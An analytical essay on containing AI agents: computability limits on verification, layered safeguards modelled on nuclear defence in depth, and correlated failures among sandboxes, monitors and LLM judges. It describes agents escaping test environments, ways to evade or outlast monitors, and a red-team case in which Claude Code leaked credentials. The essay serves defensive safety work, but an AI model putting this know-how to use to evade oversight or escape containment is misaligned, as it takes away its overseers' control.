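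The proof that Harm cannot exist is correct, but the idea is old. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces it to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The same theorem appears in arguments about alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its developers intend. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a proof that works much like HaltHarm. It constructs a program that simulates another and has the property in question only if the simulation stops.

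### Particular programs

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove properties of particular programs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI as uncontainable, acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues' result holds "only for arbitrary programs".

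An example in the 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* illustrates the difference. The preprint discusses busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. At the time, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion, because about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it is the champion, and a proof checker confirmed the result.

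Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take in the state of the whole world. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. That answer doesn't fit today's agents well, because they routinely write and run all sorts of programs.

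*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps. Developers do not build large models from such operations today. The stopping requirement would in principle let developers check a model on every input up to a fixed length, but there are too many inputs to do this in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens.

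### Why a barrier need not predict the agent

A stronger reply to the computability argument lets the agent run any program. Suppose it writes a version of HaltHarm that performs a long calculation and then tries to open the password file. The barrier protects the file even if it is impossible to work out whether the calculation will ever finish, because the program requests the file only if the calculation finishes, and the barrier refuses that request.

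This is possible because an isolation guarantee requires less than containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Their strategy must stop a run whenever there is reason to predict that it will be harmful, and allow all other runs. A barrier only has to prevent forbidden effects, and it may block harmless actions. Schneider shows that blocking more than necessary never breaks a rule that a filter can enforce, although a filter that blocks everything makes the program useless.

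Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, consider a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. The HaltHarm construction shows that no procedure can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will obey this rule. A filter can still enforce the rule by checking whether each write goes to one of 512 forbidden locations.

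The barrier is itself a program, and the engineer has to prove that it works. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the barrier is one particular program, which the engineer can keep short and write with the proof in mind.

Hamlen and colleagues also point out that an enforcement mechanism can fail because it does not observe a relevant event or because it cannot compute the right decision from what it observes. The computability argument concerns the second kind of failure. Covert channels and the processor flaws are examples of the first, since they let information cross the barrier without passing through the check. These failures seem more urgent because engineers have had to deal with them on real machines.

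The computability argument matters when someone wants to take a program the agent has written and run it outside the barrier. With no barrier to check each action, someone has to judge the program's safety in advance, and no method can judge every program correctly. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that the AI should supply a proof of safety. This avoids the problem by rejecting any program without a valid proof, even if the program is safe.

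The argument also matters if the rule is about harm itself. A filter can check whether an answer goes to the right file, but not whether it will mislead the person who reads it. Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They expect at best a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful, since people use approximate solutions for other problems of this kind.

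### Moving doubt into the assumptions

A critic could accept that proofs about barriers are possible but object that they only replace doubt about the barrier with doubt about the proof's assumptions. People who favour guarantees agree that this happens, but they think it is progress because the assumptions form a shorter list that people can inspect.

Some of the assumptions behind an isolation guarantee are easier to check than others. An engineer can read a policy that permits three actions in a minute and review a few hundred lines of start-up code in a few days. But the laboratory usually cannot inspect its processor's internal design, which the manufacturer keeps secret, and it has no way to rule out every unmodelled channel.

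The least certain assumption can also account for most of the total risk. If each of the six assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 6%. If five have a 0.1% chance each and the hardware assumption has a 5% chance, the limit is 5.5%, and making the other five certain would lower it by only half a percentage point.

*Containment Verification* also claims that because its guarantee depends on deterministic code, its assumptions do not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is right in that a more capable agent does not make Linux any more likely to contain a bug already, but such an agent is more likely to find a bug that is there. The probability that an assumption is false is therefore only an upper limit on the risk. The risk from a weak agent may be far below that limit because the agent misses most flaws, while the risk from a stronger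 one is closer to it. Assumptions about people are even less reliable, since a persuasive agent might talk someone into violating them.

### The evidence that developers publish

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores these documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper uses "containment" to mean information security that prevents people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself to outside systems. This only partly overlaps with isolating an agent during a test.

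An assessment of twelve companies found that none had proved its containment measures sufficient to meet its own thresholds. Amazon scored highest on this criterion, at 50%, because it uses formal methods to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25% for testing theirs, and the other eight scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification, and each scored 25% for it.

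A company also has to state what level of containment would be sufficient before it can prove that it has reached that level. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90% for describing the security it would need at different levels of capability. At one level, for example, even state-sponsored attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain the model. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not say what level of containment would be enough.

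These scores are for published documents, which may not reflect what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that the scoring involved judgement. A company may also have good security reasons for keeping its evidence private. The scores describe the 2025 frameworks, which companies revise.

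Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies state the assumptions behind their "assurance processes", which are meant to provide evidence that a model is safe when other measures are not enough. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that these processes need assumptions, but it did not state them for any specific process. Outsiders can inspect the assumptions behind a safety claim only if the developer writes them down and shares them.

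## The case for several independent safeguards

People who favour layered safeguards take flaws such as Spectre and Copy Fail as evidence that any safeguard, even a barrier backed by a proof, may contain a flaw nobody knows about. A laboratory that cannot check every assumption behind its barrier can still plan for the barrier to fail by arranging its safeguards so that harm requires several unrelated failures.

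People who hold this view accept proofs, since a proved barrier can be one of the layers. They object only to relying on that barrier alone.

### The product rule

Call the failures of three safeguards A, B and C, and suppose that harm happens only if all three occur. The probability of harm is then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and is always true. If the safeguards are independent, the formula simplifies to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). For example, if the laboratory's barrier, monitor and operator each fail one time in ten, and they are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

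The rule makes even mediocre safeguards valuable. A fourth independent safeguard that fails one time in ten would cut the risk to one in 10,000. To get the same result by improving only the barrier, engineers would have to cut its failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. They may not know how, because they haven't found the remaining flaws.

Layers also make it easier to gather evidence of reliability. The IAEA report of 1996 points out that when a plant has several independent levels of defence, each needs only moderate reliability, which engineers can check in practice. To have 95% confidence that a single barrier fails no more than one time in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure. With three safeguards, 39 clean tests of each, or 117 in all, would give the same confidence that none of them fails more than one time in ten. If they fail independently,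 all three would then fail together no more than one time in 1,000, but testing them separately cannot show that they are independent.

The rule also applies only to harm that has to get past every safeguard. If the agent submits a false answer to the results file, it uses an allowed channel, so neither the barrier nor a monitor that looks only for breaches helps. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) therefore recommends breadth as well as depth, with layers that cover many parts of a system and many risks in several ways. It finds similar ideas under other names in chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons.

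### Prevention, detection and limitation

The expected harm from a run is roughly the probability of a breach, times how long the breach lasts, times the damage per hour. Prevention lowers the probability, detection shortens the breach, and limits on what the agent can reach reduce the damage per hour. A laboratory that improved all three tenfold would cut the expected harm by a factor of 1,000.

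Damage isn't always proportional to time, though. An agent could copy a password in the first second, and detecting it quickly after that would not keep the password secret. The laboratory would do better to keep the password off the machine.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, calls the damage that an agent could do its "blast radius". According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius has grown as agents have become more capable and gained more access. The company limits it partly by keeping credentials out of the sandbox, so that the agent cannot leak them because of a careless user, an outside attacker or its own search for a shortcut. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, users can share a folder in a mode that lets the agent edit files but not delete them.

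Detection reduces harm only if somebody responds in time. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* treats physical barriers at nuclear sites as ways to detect and delay intruders, which are useful only in combination with a response. If guards need ten minutes to arrive, a fence that holds for two minutes won't stop a thief, but a vault that holds for twenty might. For the same reason, a sandbox that only slows an agent down can be worth having, as long as the monitor detects an escape attempt early.

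After its agents escaped a test environment, OpenAI set response times in an August 2026 technical report. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. Because an agent can do a lot in an hour, OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

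Adding a second copy of a safeguard is easy but may achieve little. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan using a learned model of their surroundings, warns that defence in depth is "not simple duplication". It recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. In the laboratory's case, a second monitor would probably miss the same breaches as the first if it read the same record with the same software. A more useful one would watch the network traffic, use different software, and alert somebody who could stop the run without asking the team that wanted the results.

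### Why the order of layers matters

Babcock and colleagues proposed arranging containment so that an agent can probe an outer layer only after breaking every layer inside it. For example, an agent in a sandbox inside a virtual machine should have to escape the sandbox before it can look for flaws in the virtual machine. They also recommended putting detectors in the outer layers, where they are harder for an agent to find and disable. If the monitor ran inside the sandbox, the agent could disable it and then work on the barrier unobserved.

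Claude Cowork shows how this works in a product. Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. It later moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine, but the code the agent writes still runs inside. Two of the design's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's operating system, so they should keep working even if the agent takes full control of that system. The separation also prevents customers' own security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

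To help developers combine dissimilar layers, Babcock and colleagues sort isolation methods into five categories: physical disconnection, restrictions in the programming language, limits set by the operating system, virtual machines, and software that imitates a processor one instruction at a time. Methods in the same category tend to have similar weaknesses, so nesting one virtual machine inside another would usually add less protection than combining a virtual machine with a restricted programming language.

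Order matters even more when the agent can try repeatedly. Adding layers does not by itself answer the argument that any imperfect barrier eventually fails. Three layers that together stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts will eventually fail, just as a single barrier with the same failure rate would.

An agent needs far fewer attempts if it can keep its progress. Suppose it gets past each of three layers one time in ten. If it can hold its position after breaking each layer, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. If it has to start again at the first layer after every failure, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average.

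Detection can force it to start again. Babcock and colleagues argue that intrusion detection makes failed attempts costly and keeps an AI from accumulating progress towards a breakout. A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *d* the probability that the monitor detects a failed one. Suppose that the laboratory ends the run for good at the first detection. The agent succeeds either on its first attempt or, if that attempt fails undetected, on a later one. Its probability *q* of ever succeeding therefore satisfies

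*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*q*, which gives *q* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *d* is one in ten, *q* is about 1%, even with no limit on the number of attempts the agent would make. Without detection, *q* is 100%. A monitor can therefore reduce certain failure to a small risk even if it misses nine out of ten failed attempts.

This is probably the best reply to the argument from repeated attempts, but it depends on how the laboratory responds to alerts. If staff restarted the same test after each alert without fixing anything, the agent would have about a 63% chance of getting out within a hundred runs. An agent that could look for flaws without triggering the monitor would also do better than the formula suggests.

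### Five levels of nuclear defence

Nuclear engineers have developed the most detailed scheme for arranging layers of safeguards. A typical water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the sealed cooling system and the containment structure. The 1996 IAEA report describes five levels of defence, the first four of which protect these barriers or limit what gets through them. The last column of the table below shows roughly what each level might correspond to in the laboratory's test.

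| Level | Aim at a nuclear plant | Main means | Possible counterpart for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation | A carefully configured sandbox, and tasks the agent can solve without outside access |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control systems and surveillance | A monitor that checks the agent's actions |
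| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Engineered safety systems and accident procedures | Automatic shutdown when the agent crosses a boundary |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Additional measures and accident management | Staff disconnect the wider network and cancel credentials |
| 5 | Reduce harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant | Staff warn organisations whose systems the agent may have reached |

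Prevention comes first because a plant usually performs worse once it leaves its normal state, which makes later measures less effective and less predictable. At the third level, engineers duplicate important systems, put the duplicates in separate places and use different designs, so that a single fire or manufacturing fault doesn't disable them all. Automatic equipment handles at least the first phase of an accident, when people are most likely to make mistakes under pressure.

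The fourth level relies more on people. Most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to work out what has gone wrong and improvise, for example by cooling the reactor with any fresh water they can find. An AI laboratory may not have that time, since an agent can copy data or reach another machine in seconds. The laboratory would then have to rely more than a nuclear plant does on prevention and automatic shutdown.

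The IAEA report also bars operators from using accident management to excuse a poor design, and from keeping a plant running without one element of defence merely because others remain. By the same rule, the laboratory should not start a run with the monitor off merely because the sandbox seems strong.

Some parts of a plant cannot have an independent backup. If the steel vessel that holds the reactor suddenly broke apart, no later level of protection could be relied on to handle the failure. Engineers therefore take several precautions to prevent it, such as choosing materials carefully, adding safety margins and inspecting the vessel regularly. The laboratory's processor may be similar if every safeguard runs on it.

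The IAEA still uses the scheme. Its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) evaluates plants against the five levels, and its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends the 1996 report to small modular reactors.

### Structuralists and rationalists

The five levels do not settle how much protection is enough. In the 1990s, US regulators were starting to rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often each chain of failures will lead to an accident. *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter and paper from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes two views of what layers are for. The committee worried that people were arbitrarily invoking defence in depth to block changes that the risk calculations supported.

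Structuralists design by repeatedly asking, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" They require certain layers, such as a containment building and an emergency plan, however unlikely their use seems. This protects the public even if analysts have overlooked a way an accident could start.

Rationalists begin with a numerical limit on risk and calculate whether the design meets it. They then add layers to compensate for whatever the calculation leaves out or estimates poorly. They need fewer extra layers when the calculation is more reliable.

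These views conflict over reactor containment. The committee noted that a pure rationalist could conceivably approve a reactor with no containment if the calculated frequency of a large early release was low enough. A structuralist would still require containment. The committee suggested limiting both the calculated risk and the uncertainty of the calculation. A design could then meet the risk target but still need better containment because the estimate was too uncertain.

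Both views have weaknesses. Structuralist rules gave US reactors a good safety record, but they sometimes imposed unnecessary burdens and missed some significant accident sequences that risk assessment later identified. Risk assessments for fire relied on subjective guesses about how many fires would be large enough to cause damage, and they left out smoke, which can also damage equipment. The committee recommended smoke barriers even though nobody could calculate how much they would reduce the risk.

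In the attached paper, J. N. Sorensen and his three co-authors acknowledge that neither the structuralist nor the rationalist view provides a reliable way to tell when there is enough defence in depth. They propose keeping the structuralist approach for the main lines of defence and using the rationalist approach for details within them. They expect the rationalist view to provide the stronger foundation eventually, once the calculations cover most of what matters. A later NRC review of the reasons given for defence in depth lists several that concern uncertainty or incomplete knowledge.

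AI developers are a long way from having such calculations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies' safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, and a rationalist would begin by setting them. The committee thought that, ideally, defence in depth should increase with the uncertainty of the risk estimate. On that principle, a rationalist should want many layers around a capable agent today. A structuralist would want them anyway, so the two views disagree mainly about whether a developer could remove some layers later, when its estimates had improved.

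### How AI developers use layers

The report by Bengio and colleagues describes defence in depth as a response to the limits of each safeguard. Training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get around this by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A developer might therefore combine a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitoring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the report's scheme as four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience. Societal resilience resembles the fifth level in nuclear safety because it prepares people outside the company for failures inside it.

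Most of that evidence concerns people misusing a model, not an agent trying to leave a sandbox, but it does show how weak current safeguards can be against persistent attackers. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, that would be about 7% per attempt.

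Anthropic divides its defences among the model, the environment it runs in, and the outside content it can reach. Training and automated classifiers make the model less likely to do something harmful. Sandboxes and network controls in the environment determine what the model can do. For outside content, Anthropic reviews the tools the model connects to, limits their permissions, and inspects what they return before the model reads it.

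Anthropic's figures show why it does not rely on the model alone. In one benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, Claude Opus 4.7 fell for about 0.1% of single attempts, but adaptive attackers succeeded about 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. A separate system that reviews the agent's actions caught about 83% of those that went beyond what the user wanted. Human approval was a weaker safeguard than it looked, because users approved about 93% of requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated.

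An internal exercise in February 2026 also showed how layers of different kinds can cover for each other. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The safeguards in the model depended on the user's instructions reflecting what the user wanted, which these did not. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by blocking the outgoing message and keeping the credentials out of reach. A somewhat better classifier would not have helped much, because the request came from the user and gave it nothing suspicious to detect.

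In its August 2026 report, OpenAI adopted a stricter principle that every security objective should have multiple, overlapping and independent controls covering prevention, detection and mitigation. For high-risk code, it requires a virtual machine sandbox and two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. It also describes independent firewalls, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and tools to stop whole groups of tests quickly. These are the company's own plans, and some of the tools were still in development when it published the report.

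OpenAI argues that independent controls force a group of agents to get around all of them at the same time. This holds only if the agents cannot keep their progress, so the speed of detection matters as much as the number of controls. The two network layers also protect against an escape only if the agents have no other way out. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected route around both layers.

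## Why safeguards fail together

A second layer of network isolation helps only if it keeps working when the first layer fails. Under the product rule, which multiplies failure rates together, three safeguards that each fail one time in ten have a one in 1,000 chance of all failing at once. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. Researchers who have tested computer programs and AI monitors have usually found that they don't, with joint failures roughly four to ten times as common as the rule predicts.

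### One shared cause

Engineers often describe common-cause failure with a single number, the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability that a common cause disables the other safeguards too.

Suppose each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of each one's failures comes from a single cause that disables them all. The shared cause strikes with probability *βp*, and each safeguard fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − *β*)*p*. The probability that all of them fail is then about

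*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

Suppose the laboratory's barrier, monitor and operator each fail with probability *p* = 0.1, and a fraction *β* = 0.1 of those failures are shared. The shared cause contributes 0.01 to the probability that all three fail, and three separate failures coincide with probability 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is 0.0107, almost eleven times the 0.001 that independence would give. A fourth safeguard would lower it only to 0.0101, and adding more could never take it below 0.01. Halving *β* would lower it to 0.0059, so the engineers would gain more by finding and removing half of the shared failures than by adding layers. Even if only 1% of failures were shared, the risk would be about 0.002, twice what the product rule predicts.

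The laboratory's three safeguards could fail together for several reasons. They might all depend on the same physical machine, or on settings that one engineer typed in. A gap in the written policy could also defeat all three. If the policy omits an action it should forbid, the barrier will allow that action, the monitor will not flag it, and an operator who checks the policy will see nothing wrong.

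The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan shows how one cause can defeat safeguards that look separate. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami higher than the plant's defences flooded the site and left only one emergency generator usable. A few others stayed dry, but the water had reached the panels that distributed their power. Some reactors also lost their batteries. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

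Testing each generator on its own would have shown how often it failed to start, but not that a flood could stop nearly all of them at once. The one generator that kept running stood on higher ground and was cooled by air, while most of the others needed seawater. Operators used it to keep two other reactors cool.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can also fail together even when they share no parts and their builders never meet. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a study of N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote among the results, in the hope that the programs will fail independently.

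Eckhardt and Lee imagined a whole population of programmers who could write the program. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input *x*. Later researchers call this the difficulty of the input. Now pick two programmers at random. On one particular input their failures are independent, so both programs fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

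The product rule predicts the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, and it cannot be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that even programs written by independently chosen programmers fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

In the laboratory example, each escape attempt is an input and each safeguard is a program. Suppose that a safeguard misses 90% of attempts, the easy ones, with probability 0.01, and the other 10%, the hard ones, with probability 0.91. Its average failure rate is still 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1. The squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0729, so two such safeguards both fail on about 8.3% of attempts, while the product rule gives 1%. The second safeguard helps little because nearly all the attempts that get past the first are hard.

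The table compares the probability that all the safeguards fail together under the three sets of assumptions. Each safeguard fails one time in ten under all three.

| Number of safeguards | Independent | One tenth of failures shared | One tenth of attempts hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 | 0.039 |

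When some cases are hard for every safeguard, adding more safeguards can keep lowering the risk, but only very slowly. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe joint failure, since its probability varies with the input. They also found that for plausible levels of shared error, assuming independence gives estimates that "fail to be conservative".

The model treats the safeguards as random draws from one population. This assumption fits two monitors built in similar ways better than it fits a sandbox and a human operator, which may be prone to failing in different cases.

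### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each one so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

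Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed. The gap was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

Recruiting students from different universities did not help, since every common fault the researchers analysed involved programs from both. In one geometry fault, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the two cases. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave strikingly similar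 answers.

Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

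In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI programming agents, using 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed a set of 200 tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

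Redundancy still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very poor program, which other programs could easily outvote, caused more than half of the single-program failures. No group of three failed on more than 419 inputs, and in each of the three languages at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs. Voting seems to have removed the unusual mistakes but not the common one. These results again come from a single problem with one specification.

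### Checks on an agent's actions

Yang measured dependence between five safeguards for AI agents, each of which reads an action the agent proposes, such as a command, before the computer carries it out. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

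The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would have gotten past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so independent errors would have let 1.1% of the actions past both, but 5.2% got past.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(P_joint) / ln(*g*)

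P_joint is the observed rate at which all the checks miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The value of *n* is 2 for two independent checks and 1 for two checks that have the same miss rate and always fail together. For the two judges above, *n* is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have.

A check could also refer an action to a human reviewer. When Yang counted these referrals as misses, pairs of judges scored between 1.22 and 1.44, and the rules combined with one judge scored between 1.86 and 2.09.

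Pairing models from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included the OpenAI judge scored slightly higher than pairs of Anthropic judges. However, the OpenAI judge referred far more actions to a human, and Yang had no record of its exact model version or settings. Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and recorded which model answered every request. Pairs of the DeepSeek judge with each of the other four judges scored between 1.26 and 1.34 under the stricter count, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic judges.

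A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter count, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because those cases were already easy for the judges.

The good result for rules has limits. Yang did not detect dependence between the rules and the judges, but had too little data to establish independence, and the statistical tests planned for that purpose failed. On another team's set of risky programs, the rules and judges were only about halfway between full dependence and independence. In an area that the rules did not cover well, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Even if such a check fails independently of its partner, it still lets through about half of what the partner misses.

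Yang also tried to estimate how much of the judges' dependence came from some cases being hard for every judge, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The data could not show what caused the rest.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Other research suggests that a judge from another company adds so little because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and may pick up the same misconceptions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists other things models can share, including an earlier model they descend from, safety training methods, and the software that runs them. Two organisations can be legally and financially separate and still license the same model.

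Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. A simple count of agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate give results of the same kind, both right or both wrong, on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure, called error consistency, corrects for this:

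*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 95% of questions, *k* would be 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

Research has found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using a different measure, also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

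Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches might be too generous in the same way.

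This evidence comes mostly from exam-style questions, whereas a monitor has to notice harmful actions. Better models also leave fewer questions unsolved, and those that remain may be unusually hard or contain errors, which could explain some of the similarity. Yang's results for actions point in the same direction, but they do not test whether dependence grows with capability. If it does, upgrading every judge might lower each one's miss rate but reduce the benefit of having several.

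### Seven alignment techniques

Developers also count on training to make the agent itself less likely to misbehave, and often combine several techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether such techniques would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers and training rewards the better ones.
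- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and change patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
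- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

Dung and Mai then listed seven conditions under which a technique might have a non-negligible chance of failing, and judged from published research which techniques each condition would affect. Their summary follows, without the combinations they marked as unclear.

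| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
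| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to add to current models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai think this is because all three rely on the usual way of training models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that affects both. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

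This argument concerns what could happen and includes no measurements of failure. Two techniques might share a condition and still both have a good chance of working in it, so the number of shared conditions doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. A different list of conditions could also give different results. Some of the judgements are unsettled. Dung and Mai write that AIs trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their summary marks the technique as safe from both. They call the analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a misaligned system. Those measures could supply some of the missing diversity.

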